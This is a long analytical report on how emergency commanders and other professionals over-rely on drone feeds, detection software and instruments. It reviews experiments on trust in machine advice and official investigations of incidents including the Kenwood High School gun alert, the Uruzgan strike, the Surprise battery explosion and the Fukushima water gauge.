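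The strength of the bias was a little more consistent. In 113 of the 169 pairs of commanders that can be ranked on both occasions (67%, compared with 50% by chance), the commander who was more reluctant at the first fire was also more reluctant at the second. The measure is also noisy, because with a dozen statements of each kind, one different answer can change a commander's score from no bias to some bias. The study is reasonable evidence that commanders make both kinds of mistake, but weak evidence that an individual commander can be labelled as one type.

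An earlier study with table-top exercises had found no consistency. Sallis and colleagues suggest that people fall back on habits when they are under stress, so a personal bias appears only when the stakes are high. This is plausible, and it is consistent with a study of paramedics described in *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026). In a very stressful simulated cardiac emergency, the paramedics kept up their well-rehearsed checklist actions but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. However, nobody has compared the same commanders' bias in relaxed and stressful versions of one exercise.

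Commanders who accept information readily and those who are reluctant to accept it could both over-rely on a feed. The first group may well be more likely to act on a false detection. But if a drone wrongly shows an empty yard and a neighbour insists that someone is in it, a reluctant commander may dismiss the neighbour and continue to believe the drone. The statements in these exercises did not separate information from machines and information from people, so it is unclear from them which a reluctant commander would doubt.

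### How a feed could fix the type of incident

A drone that arrives before the first fire engine can give the commander the cue they use to recognise the type of incident. Suppose its thermal camera shows a bright patch along the roof of an old house. The commander, still on the road, takes this for an attic fire and plans to send a crew upstairs. But the fire is in the basement, directly below where the crew would be working, and its heat has risen to the roof through gaps inside the walls.

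In this example, the camera correctly shows a hot roof, but the commander misinterprets the heat, and later cues may not correct the mistake. The commander could take smoke at ground level for smoke drifting down from the attic. An officer who had walked up to the house first might have seen the basement window glowing and recognised a different kind of fire.

A feed can also strengthen one cue and leave out another that should change the plan. Cohen-Hatton and Honey describe a commander who learns that people are trapped and sends a crew in at once, although the smoke suggests that a backdraft is imminent. A backdraft is an explosive burst of flame that occurs when air reaches a fire that has run short of oxygen. A detection box around a person at a window would make the rescue more compelling but give the commander no information about the smoke.

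The promise of a feed may also lead commanders to delay decisions. CREST notes that commanders who lack information sometimes put off a decision until more arrives, while the incident gets worse. A drone due in 90 seconds makes waiting easier to justify. Waiting may be sensible if the drone's view could change the plan, but otherwise it delays the decision without any benefit.

All of this is inferred from how commanders decide without machines. Experiments that gave people machine advice in emergencies provide more direct evidence, although the people and machines differed from incident commanders and their automated sensors.

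### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known of these experiments, a mock fire at Georgia Tech. A robot led each of the 26 participants to a meeting room, but guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When each participant opened the door, the robot was outside, pointing the way out, and all 26 followed its directions.

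Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. When it performed badly, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. In the smoke, it pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, although participants had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs. The project, including some smaller follow-up tests, had 42 volunteers, most of them students.

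The main result is less alarming than it sounds. Finding a meeting room is a different task from finding a fire exit, and a person might reasonably assume that the building's owner had programmed an emergency robot with the exits. The experiment also didn't compare the robot with a human guide or an illuminated arrow, which people might have followed just as readily. Still, participants could have left safely without trusting the robot, by going back the way they came.

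The participants' behavior in the follow-up tests is harder to justify. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Some followed its directions even though furniture blocked the room. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself.

People were much less forgiving in a simulation. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) asked online participants to escape from two virtual mazes against the clock, with or without a robot guide. After the robot performed poorly in the first maze, 53% said they trusted it less, and 50% said so when the story involved an emergency. Those who said they trusted the robot were much more likely to choose it (a correlation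 of 0.745).

The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that participants in the building saw the robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it under the time pressure of an emergency. The kind of failure may also matter. In the mazes, the robot failed at the same job it was about to do again, while in the building it had failed at an easier, unrelated one. Similarly, students in the Berlin experiments learned to watch for the particular kind of error they had experienced.

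People can also follow a crowd instead of a robot. In simulated evacuations described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023), most participants followed a crowd running towards a different exit. In a related experiment, described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

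Unlike commanders, evacuees have no training for the situation and no responsibility for anyone else, so following an official-looking machine's instructions may be the best they can do. Commanders can also usually radio someone to ask.

### Call-takers and clinicians

In a 2021 randomised trial by Blomberg and colleagues, software analysed emergency calls and alerted call-takers when it suspected a cardiac arrest. The alerts did not significantly improve the call-takers' recognition of cardiac arrests. The call-takers may have ignored good alerts, or they may have already recognised most of the same cases, so the trial does not prove that they relied too little on the alerts.

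In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) examine in more detail how clinicians used advice. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians who treat serious injuries. In an online experiment, each clinician listened to reports on 12 simulated patients, all based on real children, and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish deciding.

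The clinicians had no help with three patients. For another three, a screen summarised the findings as they came in, and for the remaining six it also gave recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers wrote the recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong. The clinicians knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

In about half of the decisions, the clinicians chose an answer after hearing only the ambulance crew's report and the first vital signs, before any findings from the hospital examination. They later changed their answer in 89 of 816 decisions (11%), although changing it took only a click. This is some of the best evidence that emergency professionals settle on an interpretation from the first few cues. A commander who has already sent crews into a building would find it much harder to change course.

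Wrong advice did little damage. On 31 occasions, a clinician had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and only two of those answers changed. On another 12, the clinician had not yet answered, and six of the answers they then gave were wrong. The advice could therefore have caused at most eight of the 34 wrong answers that clinicians gave after seeing a wrong recommendation. Most of the others were mistakes made before the advice appeared.

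The clinicians were almost as likely to keep their answers when the advice was good. Of the 66 times a clinician chose a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they kept the wrong answer 51 times (77%). Without help, the clinicians were right only about 56% of the time, so a system that was right 75% of the time deserved more weight than they gave it. But they had no way of knowing that, and the cases were deliberately difficult. For brain surgery, the "right" answer was whatever had happened to the real patient, which a good surgeon might dispute.

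Overall, clinicians made correct decisions more often with the summary and recommendations than with no help (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The recommendations may not explain all of this improvement. Answers that clinicians settled on before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time in this condition, compared with 55% when they had only the summary, although the two screens were the same up to that point.

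Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the advice, and 12 said they had ignored it. One junior surgeon worried about being afraid to contradict the system in a real emergency because they would assume its training reflected the best standard of care. If junior fire officers feel the same, they may be more inclined to accept a feed than the senior officers in the Gloucestershire exercises were.

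Experienced commanders may not resist a misleading feed as well as these clinicians resisted wrong advice. The clinicians usually had their own answer before they saw the machine's, but a drone's picture often reaches the commander before they have formed a view. A commander as reluctant to change their mind as the clinicians were would then keep the machine's interpretation.

### What responders say about machines

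Interviews suggest that many responders are wary of machine advice. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians across the United States, who were concerned about the reliability of AI, how well it accounts for context and its effect on their professional autonomy. *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, draws on interviews with firefighters in Thailand and on field trials. The firefighters often preferred hearing from a dedicated drone pilot to relying on information from an autonomous drone. One coordinator explained that automatic alerts can be ambiguous, so the team asks a pilot to confirm them before acting. During the trials, several firefighters found that spoken messages from drones added to the information overload.

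These are stated preferences, and the researchers did not measure what the firefighters did when an alert was wrong. Asking for a pilot's report is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the pilot is usually looking at the same feed, so the report is not an independent check. A good pilot can still report when the camera is pointing the wrong way or the image has frozen.

A small drone study produced much more favourable opinions. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant built on a model that interprets images and text. Seven people monitored a simulated drone as it collected information about casualties, once with the assistant and once without. On average, they rated their trust in the assistant at 4.64 out of 5. On the same scale, their ratings of mental demand fell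 from 2.29 to 1.43 with its help, and of frustration from 2.86 to 1.86.

The paper describes the participants' experience with computer games but not any experience with emergencies. Each task lasted about five minutes, and the researchers did not report giving anyone faulty advice or checking whether decisions improved. The high trust score therefore shows that people liked the assistant, but not whether they would have noticed it sending a drone away from a casualty, especially since trust ratings did not predict how much the Army aviators used their automation.

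### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether incident commanders under time pressure notice a fault in a drone feed. Any figure for how often commanders over-rely on such feeds is therefore extrapolated from other people or other tasks.

The experiment would be feasible because training centres like those in the Gloucestershire study already run realistic incidents with role players. Researchers could add a drone video that doesn't show a casualty. A crew behind the building would know about the casualty but mention it only if the commander asked. The researchers would give some commanders plenty of time and others very little, and record who asked. They would also need runs with an accurate feed and with no feed, because a commander who fails to ask might have done the same without a drone.

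The hard part would be finding enough commanders. If 60% of them asked when they had time and 30% did when they were hurried, researchers would need about 42 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total of 84 is more than four times as many as Sallis and colleagues tested, and it doesn't include the runs with an accurate feed or no feed. Researchers could also show each officer the faulty feed only once, because anyone who discovered the trick would probably check more carefully the next time.

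## Why a remote picture is accepted when it cannot be checked

Even a commander who remembers to ask for a check may not be able to get one. The drone may show a yard that no crew can reach, or a roof that could collapse before anyone can inspect it. In most of the laboratory studies, participants could find the evidence against the machine with a click or a glance, so the studies provide little evidence of how people behave when they have only the machine's picture.

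### Checks that are skipped, too slow or impossible

Suppose a drone's thermal video shows an empty yard behind a burning warehouse, and the commander must decide whether to move the search crew elsewhere. If a firefighter is standing at the yard gate and nobody radios to ask, the commander has skipped an available check. If the nearest firefighter needs six minutes to reach the gate and the wall above the yard may fall in three minutes, a check is possible but would take too long. If fire has cut off the yard and no witness or second camera has a view of it, the commander has no independent way to check the video.

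Under the rule for when a check is worth making, only the commander who ignores the firefighter at the gate could be over-relying. A commander who has no useful check available cannot have checked too little, but can still believe the video too firmly and choose a plan that works only if the video is right. Training people to check more would not prevent this mistake.

It isn't always obvious whether a remote picture can be checked. A yard that no crew can reach may have a night watchman who would answer the phone.

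People may also skip a check because they would have to give up something else they want. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined going on holiday and leaving a robot to feed their cat. They could phone to check, but would miss a jungle trip if they did. The robot failed after several successful feedings, and the researchers counted anyone who had skipped the call as overtrusting the robot. That label is fair only if the risk to the cat outweighed the trip. A commander who makes a check usually gives up something more important than a jungle trip, such as a crew's time.

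### What the camera leaves out

Video fills the screen whether the camera covers the whole yard or a third of it. Forest canopy, damaged buildings, smoke and poor light can hide the ground from a camera pointing straight down, according to *Active Visual Perception* (2025). Tilting the camera can help. In forest experiments with hidden objects, software that chose slanted views improved visibility beneath the trees.

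Drones don't provide first-hand sights and sounds, so Wayne Baker, a retired Texas fire chief who had joined the drone maker DJI, advised in Firehouse that crews should still walk round a burning building first, then use the drone to monitor changes. His advice is more persuasive because his employer sells drones.

Thermal cameras have further blind spots because they detect heat from the nearest surface. They can't see through walls or ordinary glass, and shiny paint or flooring can reflect heat from elsewhere, according to Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Where Can't I Use a Thermal Imaging Camera*. A casualty behind a closed window may therefore be invisible. The display also shows the temperature of a surface, which firefighters often mistake for the air temperature, according to Fire Engineering.

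Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Thermal Imaging* explains that sunshine on a brick wall can mask the heat of a fire inside, and that a scan of the ground floor may not reveal a fire in the basement. Insulation can also hide a fire by keeping a ceiling cool while the timber above it burns. A thermal image can also suggest a hazard that isn't there. Cool water on a floor can look like a hole, according to the magazine's *Thermal Imaging Limitations*.

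Researchers have partly overcome tree cover by combining thermal images taken along a drone's flight path. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes field experiments in which this method found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert on planned routes. But the drone flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and covered only about six hectares in eight flights. The method also works only if people keep still and are warmer than their surroundings.

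### Old symbols and wrong places

A map symbol stays where it is until something updates it. If a casualty walks away at one metre per second, a symbol that is 90 seconds old may be 90 metres from the casualty. Frozen video can be even harder to recognise, because a frozen picture of an empty yard looks like a live one.

A fresh symbol may also be in the wrong place. *Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness During UAV-Driven Search and Rescue* (2024) reports errors in the calculated positions of points visible in drone video. The average error was 1.3 metres when the drone was 10 metres up, 2.5 metres at 20 and 2.9 metres at 30. It also grew as the camera tilted away from straight down, so positions are less accurate in the slanted views that reveal more under trees. Errors can be far larger at long range. *Distant Object Localisation from Noisy Image Segmentation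 Sequences* (2025) gives expected errors of 50 to 200 metres for targets about 0.7 and 1.8 kilometres from the drone.

Building outlines can be out of place on a drone map. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters*, compared 21,619 outlines, which software had drawn from earlier satellite images, with drone maps from nine disasters in the United States. The average distance between the outlines and the buildings in the drone images was 2.8 metres, ranging from 1.7 metres for Hurricane Ida to 4.9 metres for Hurricane Laura. In a row of five-metre-wide houses, an error of 2.8 metres can place a casualty in the wrong house.

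The errors came from the satellite images, the drawing of the outlines, the difference in resolution between satellite and drone, the drone's GPS, and the software that stitched its photographs together. They varied in size and direction within a single map, so shifting the whole layer could not correct them, and a commander who saw one house line up could not assume that the next street would.

### People the software misses

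*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes a trial of detection software during the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who had disappeared in Japan. Local authorities initially decided against drones because the dense canopy made success unlikely, according to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023). Her family later brought in private teams, whose drones collected the 18,759 images that Manzini and Murphy analysed.

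The better of their two versions of the software found 84% of the people in a standard set of test photographs. In the images from Japan, it routinely missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. The researchers reviewed every image it marked, but the work with both versions produced only four they thought worth sending to the search teams, and none led to the missing woman. One likely reason for the poor results is that people in the test photographs often wear bright, clean clothes and stand in the open, while missing people are often muddy and tend to seek shelter.

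Only the search team's presence in the pictures let the researchers see that the software was failing to detect people. If it had missed the hiker, the result would have looked the same as a correct search of ground with no one on it.

Venkat and Anjali found a similar gap. A standard detector detected about 45% of the people in mountain search photographs from places absent from its training data. In their own drone footage from 117 metres up, a walking person was among the detector's 16 strongest candidates in up to 92% of frames. A motionless person in earth-coloured clothes was among them in 0 to 7.5% of frames, depending on the detector. The test was small and covered one site, but an unconscious casualty is more like the motionless person than the walker.

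Bad weather and darkness can make detection worse, but by different amounts. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) altered daylight photographs to simulate disaster conditions and tested three detectors on them. With simulated rain, the detectors missed at most 11% of the people they had found in clear conditions on one of the two sets of photographs. With severe low light, they missed everyone they had found in clear conditions on both sets. In 300 real night-time drone photographs, detection software found 2 of 759 people. A fire service would normally send a thermal camera at night, so this is mainly a warning about using software trained on daylight pictures.

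The commander may not be able to tell from the picture how many people the software is missing. One detector found 39% of people through heavy simulated smoke and 6% through simulated dust, although the two reduced the picture's contrast by almost the same amount.

### One source that looks like several

A merged map can hide where its information came from and how old it is. A green "clear" symbol may look the same whether a firefighter reported the yard empty a minute ago or software classified it as empty from ten-minute-old video. Prominent symbols may also draw attention away from everything else. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, argue that strong cues can improve short-term performance but narrow attention, so that operators lose their overview.

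Counting several reports from one feed as separate confirmations is misleading. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is in a back room, and the software is ten times as likely to mark the room when it is occupied as when it is empty. A mark raises the chance to 53%. Marks from three independent sources of that quality would raise it to 99%. But if the drone pilot, the dispatcher and a crew leader are all reading the same mark, the chance is still 53%.

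### What "nothing found" is worth

A search that finds no one is especially easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance someone is in a search area, and that a casualty is equally likely to be anywhere in it. A drone can see 60% of the area, and roofs and trees hide the rest. The software finds 85% of the people in view and never raises a false alarm.

If someone is there, the drone can fail to find them in two ways. There is a 0.4 chance that they are out of view, and a 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 chance that they are in view but the software misses them. The total is 0.49. If nobody is there, the drone always finds nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

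chance someone is there = (0.5 × 0.49) ÷ (0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 1) = 33%

A commander who forgets the hidden part of the area would use 0.15 instead of 0.49 and get 13%. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the two answers.

| Situation | Correct chance that someone is there | Chance if the commander forgets the hidden area |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 33% | 13% |
| A second flight over the same ground also finds nothing | 29% | 2% |
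| The software finds only 45% of people in view | 42% | 35% |
| The casualty has only a 30% chance of being in the visible part | 43% | 13% |

The second flight is the most misleading because it makes the forgetful commander almost certain that the area is empty, but hardly changes the true chance that it is, since it covers the same ground. Even this small change assumes that the two flights make independent errors. If the software misses a motionless person once because of the colour of their clothes, it will probably miss them again.

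The last row may be the most realistic, since people often shelter under things that hide them from a camera. Even in the original example, 27 of the 33 percentage points come from the hidden part of the area and only 6 from the part the drone has covered. A crew should therefore start searching under the roofs and trees.

The team looking for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, faced the same problem on a much larger scale. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the underwater beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. After two sonar searches also failed, French investigators asked analysts to map where the wreck was likely to be (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*).

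The analysts allowed that the wreck could still be in the areas where the ships had listened for its beacons and heard nothing. They capped any sensor's chance of detecting its target at 90%, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had been too optimistic in earlier searches. With two working beacons, the ships would still have had a 99% chance of hearing at least one. But the analysts estimated that each beacon had only an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that if one failed, the other probably had too. This reduced the chance of hearing a beacon to 77%, so the areas the ships had covered kept 23% of their earlier weight on the map instead of 1%.

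The analysts still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. In April 2011, a new search found the wreck within a week, in an area the ships had thoroughly covered. The wreck lay in a high-probability zone on the second map. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, but the beacon produced no signal.

### Ice the pilots could not see

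Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested how pilots used advice about icing. Ice on the wings or tail can cause a stall, in which the affected surface stops producing enough lift. Wing and tail stalls require largely opposite responses, and pilots cannot see the tail from the cockpit.

Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered ice. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a display that showed what to do about it. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands.

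Ice also changes how an aircraft handles, so the pilots may have had some evidence that the advice was wrong, if they could interpret it in time. The results therefore don't show what people do when they have no contrary evidence, and each group had only nine pilots.

### Random advice after a brief look

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had no way to check. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered, a robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never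 learned whether they or the robot had been right.

The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but it disagreed with participants at random, half the time, whether they were right or wrong. The first experiment tested 135 students and the second 423 people online.

| Result | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
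| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The students' results are safer to use. Holbrook and colleagues report that people whose first answer was right were less likely to change it. That fits the 41.3% figure only if online participants' first answers were right more than 75% of the time when the robot disagreed, well above their overall rate of 65.0%.

When the robot agreed with participants, their average confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale in both experiments, although its agreement carried no information. A commander whose first impression matches the feed may likewise become more confident and see no reason to look again.

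Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are strongly disposed to trust unreliable AI. That is partly fair, but the students had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing. A robot that was right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the students', would still have disagreed with a typical student about four times in 12, compared with six for the random robot. Few people could tell the two robots apart without knowing any of the answers. The students who changed their answers had also been less sure of them, with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

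The researchers designed the task to create uncertainty, and the task does not resemble real target identification. They call for tests with military, police and emergency medical personnel. A commander would usually know more about the incident than these participants knew about their targets, and could often ask to see the picture again.

### When there is only one source

A commander with only one source may have good reason to accept it. Rejecting a drone's picture doesn't provide a better one, and someone may die while the commander waits for certainty. If the feed is usually right, acting on it is better than guessing. It is also unfair to judge the commander afterwards by evidence that nobody could have obtained in time.

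This defence doesn't cover every case in which people defer to a machine about something they can't see. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes an experiment in which people playing a game with a robot could take a visible brick of the highest possible value or a hidden one the robot pointed to. The hidden brick couldn't be worth more, but people chose it about 30% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that some may have been trying to be kind to the robot.

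The defence also justifies acting on the picture, but not believing it completely. It is hard to judge how much to believe it. McGuirl and Sarter point out in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that operators often know only a system's overall reliability, which makes it difficult to decide whether to follow it in a particular case. A commander can still treat the picture as provisional by recording "nobody seen in the open part of the yard at 14:10" instead of "yard clear", and by deciding what new information would change the plan. The commander can also ask, as the analysts' second map suggests, where the casualty would be if the camera had failed.

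The commander can also choose a plan that is easy to reverse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sending the search crew to another fire gains 10 units if the yard is empty and loses 100 if someone is there. Keeping the crew nearby, on a job it can drop at once, gains 7 units if the yard is empty and loses 20 if someone is there. Sending the crew away is better only if the chance that someone is in the yard is below about 3.6%. A commander who cannot tell whether that chance is 13% or 33% can still decide, because keeping the crew nearby is better in either case.

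Commanders cannot always choose a plan they can reverse. They can recall a crew from the next street, but they cannot undo the rush of air into a burning room after someone opens the door. Waiting can also look reversible when it isn't, because the fire may soon block the only way in.

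## What investigated emergencies show

Official investigators have examined several emergencies in which people acted on remote or automatic information, and at least one in which commanders had to manage without it. Their findings show what people did when lives were at stake, a condition no experiment can reproduce. None of the five cases in the table involves a fire commander misled by a drone, and there appears to be no official investigation of such a case yet. The last column gives roughly how long people had to question or obtain the information.

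| Emergency | Information people had | What was true | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood High School, Maryland, 2025 | Software had flagged a possible gun | A student was holding a bag of crisps | 13 minutes from the alert to the principal's report |
| Uruzgan, Afghanistan, 2010 | A drone crew reported a convoy of armed men | The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians | 3.5 hours of tracking |
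| Surprise, Arizona, 2019 | Toxic gas near a battery store had fallen to an acceptable level | The store still held explosive gas | 93 minutes from the team's arrival to opening the door |
| Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, Japan, 2011 | A gauge showed water covering the reactor fuel | The fuel was uncovered and melting | Nearly 7 hours from the reading to the first fresh water |
| Grenfell Tower, London, 2017 | No helicopter pictures reached the fire commanders | Fire had entered many flats | About an hour from the helicopter's arrival to the order to evacuate |

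### A cancelled alert that still brought armed police

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed.

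On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a student sitting outside Kenwood High School. The alert went out at 7:04, and three people had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, and police drew their guns on Allen.

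Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

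The principal therefore did try to check, but enlarging the image was a weak check because the same image had misled the software. It may also have distracted the principal from the reviewers' verdict. Whether the call to the police officer was over-reliance depends on how hard the safety staff were to reach. Reporting the image was defensible if nobody answered and it seemed to show a gun, but if another minute on the phone would have produced an answer, it was worth waiting, since the principal's report came 13 minutes after the alert anyway.

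Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police, so an unreviewed alert is weak evidence of a gun. The system therefore depends heavily on the people who review its alerts. Yet 15 people received this alert, ten of them in the police department, and any of them could have acted on it without knowing about the cancellation.

With that many recipients, someone will eventually make this mistake, even if everyone is very careful. Suppose a dozen people besides the reviewers see every alert, and each wrongly acts on one cancelled alert in 10,000. Over 1,000 cancelled alerts, there is about a 70% chance that at least one person will wrongly act on one. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts.

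The officers who confronted Allen may have known even less than the principal. The school system says they were answering a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If the call was worded that way, they could not have known that the report came from software or that three people had already rejected it.

School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended. That is a fair description of the review, which corrected the error within two minutes, but not everyone who had received the alert received the correction. The inspector general also could not verify the school system's account of its training because investigators received no attendance records.

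The cause of the false alert remains unclear. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, while a company spokesperson said lighting and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software. His grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported the same alert about a white student, which that finding does not address.

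### Drone video in someone else's words

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed 23 civilians, according to the Southeast Missourian. US special forces and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents nearby, and their commander believed the vehicles were bringing reinforcements. More than 30 civilians were in the vehicles, according to the official US announcement of the investigation's findings, published by the military media service DVIDS.

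The crew of a Predator drone had watched the convoy from an air force base in Nevada for three and a half hours, according to a news report reposted by Live News World (2010). Observers reported adult men "moving tactically" and apparently providing security whenever the vehicles stopped. The drone crew did not notice the women in the convoy. They spotted two children nearby, but the information they passed on led ground troops to believe that the vehicles carried only armed men of military age.

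Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that did not fit an attacking force, as The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* reports. McHale also blamed poorly functioning command posts, which had not given the ground commander the evidence and analysis they should have. CTV News also reports that the order to attack rested on inaccurate information from the drone crew and a flawed analysis by NATO commanders.

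The published findings do not mention any software that identified the people in the vehicles. The crew interpreted the video, and the commander acted on what the crew and the command posts reported. Uruzgan is therefore a poor example of automation bias, but it shows how doubts about remote video can be left out of the reports that reach the person acting on them. A fire commander who hears "nobody in the yard" from a drone pilot faces a similar problem, because the pilot may have seen something and decided that it didn't matter.

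The commander had time to ask more questions. If someone had asked the crew directly whether they had seen any women or children, they might have mentioned the two children.

More than 30 lives were at stake and there were hours to spare, so the information behind the decision to attack should have been verified more thoroughly. The commander's share of the blame is harder to judge. A commander who receives a confident report with the contrary evidence removed is in much the same position as one whose supplier understates a sensor's error rate. Neither can tell how much checking the information needs without knowing that it is unreliable.

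McHale's findings mostly concern how people reported and analysed what the drone showed, although the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) observed that the rebuke drew rare attention to the military's reliance on drones for live intelligence. The US Air Force's summary of the same investigation (2010) refers to discrepancies in communication, experience and decision-making among ground and air units. More video would not have corrected these failings, and a crew convinced that it was watching insurgents might have seen more signs of them in the extra footage.

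### Readings that did not settle the question

Responders in Surprise, Arizona, took their own measurements and repeated them on 19 April 2019. Fire Safety Research Institute's *Four Firefighters Injured In Lithium-Ion Battery Energy Storage System Explosion* (2020) describes a failure in a large battery store that supplied the grid. Some of its cells had gone into thermal runaway, in which an overheating cell produces more heat and sets off its neighbours. A smoke detector raised the alarm at about 16:55 and triggered the release of a fire-suppressing gas.

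A hazardous materials team arrived at 18:28 and found low white clouds drifting from the structure. The team went in close several times with gas meters, chemical test tubes and thermal cameras, and each time measured dangerous levels of hydrogen cyanide and carbon monoxide. At about 19:50 the white mixture stopped flowing. The team's leaders drew up a plan with senior fire officers and representatives of the companies that owned, designed and maintained the store. On a final entry, the team found that both gases had fallen below an acceptable threshold nearby. They opened the door at about 20:01, and three minutes later the gas inside exploded and seriously injured all four members of the team.

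The institute's account does not suggest that the final readings were wrong. They showed that the air outside was less poisonous, but the team also needed to know whether the structure contained enough flammable gas to explode. The team could not tell this from the end of the white cloud either. The batteries might have stopped producing gas, in which case the danger was passing, or the gas already produced might no longer have been escaping. If the cloud was about equally likely to end in either case, its ending should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

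The team took repeated readings and consulted the people who should have known the equipment best, so it would be unfair to call them careless. But none of those checks measured the gas behind the door. The institute recommended gas monitoring that crews can read remotely, explosion protection, better training and full-scale tests of firefighting tactics. These recommendations address missing equipment and knowledge, and would have helped this team more than being told to check more.

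The team could still have concluded from the good readings only that toxic gas was down outside. That would have been accurate and left the state of the interior open, while concluding that the scene was getting safer would have gone beyond the evidence. No published experiment on automation bias covers the mistake of drawing too broad a conclusion from accurate readings, because participants usually receive wrong information about what they have to judge.

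An instrument gave a false reading during the Fukushima disaster. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power at the nuclear plant, and Unit 1 lost most of its instruments and cooling. At 21:19 a gauge indicated that the water was 0.2 metres above the top of the fuel, although according to TEPCO, the plant's operator, nobody was injecting water into the reactor by then. TEPCO estimates that the reactor vessel had already developed a major leak between 20:00 and 21:00. Molten debris began to fall to the bottom of the vessel around midnight, fresh water injection started at about 04:00, and the vessel's bottom failed at about 06:00.

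The reactor's water-level gauge compared the water in the reactor with a column of water in a separate pipe. When the water in the pipe boiled away, the gauge showed more water in the reactor than there was. In a report published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, a government investigation committee examined such false readings because they affected how well anyone could judge the reactor's condition.

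The reading was less obviously absurd at the time than it seems now, because managers in the site's emergency centre believed that a backup cooling system, the isolation condenser, was still working. If it had been, the water level might have held up without anyone pumping water in. The reading therefore seemed plausible, and it also reinforced their belief that the condenser was working. The government committee criticised this misunderstanding. Checking the condenser itself would have been better than rereading the gauge, which would have repeated the error.

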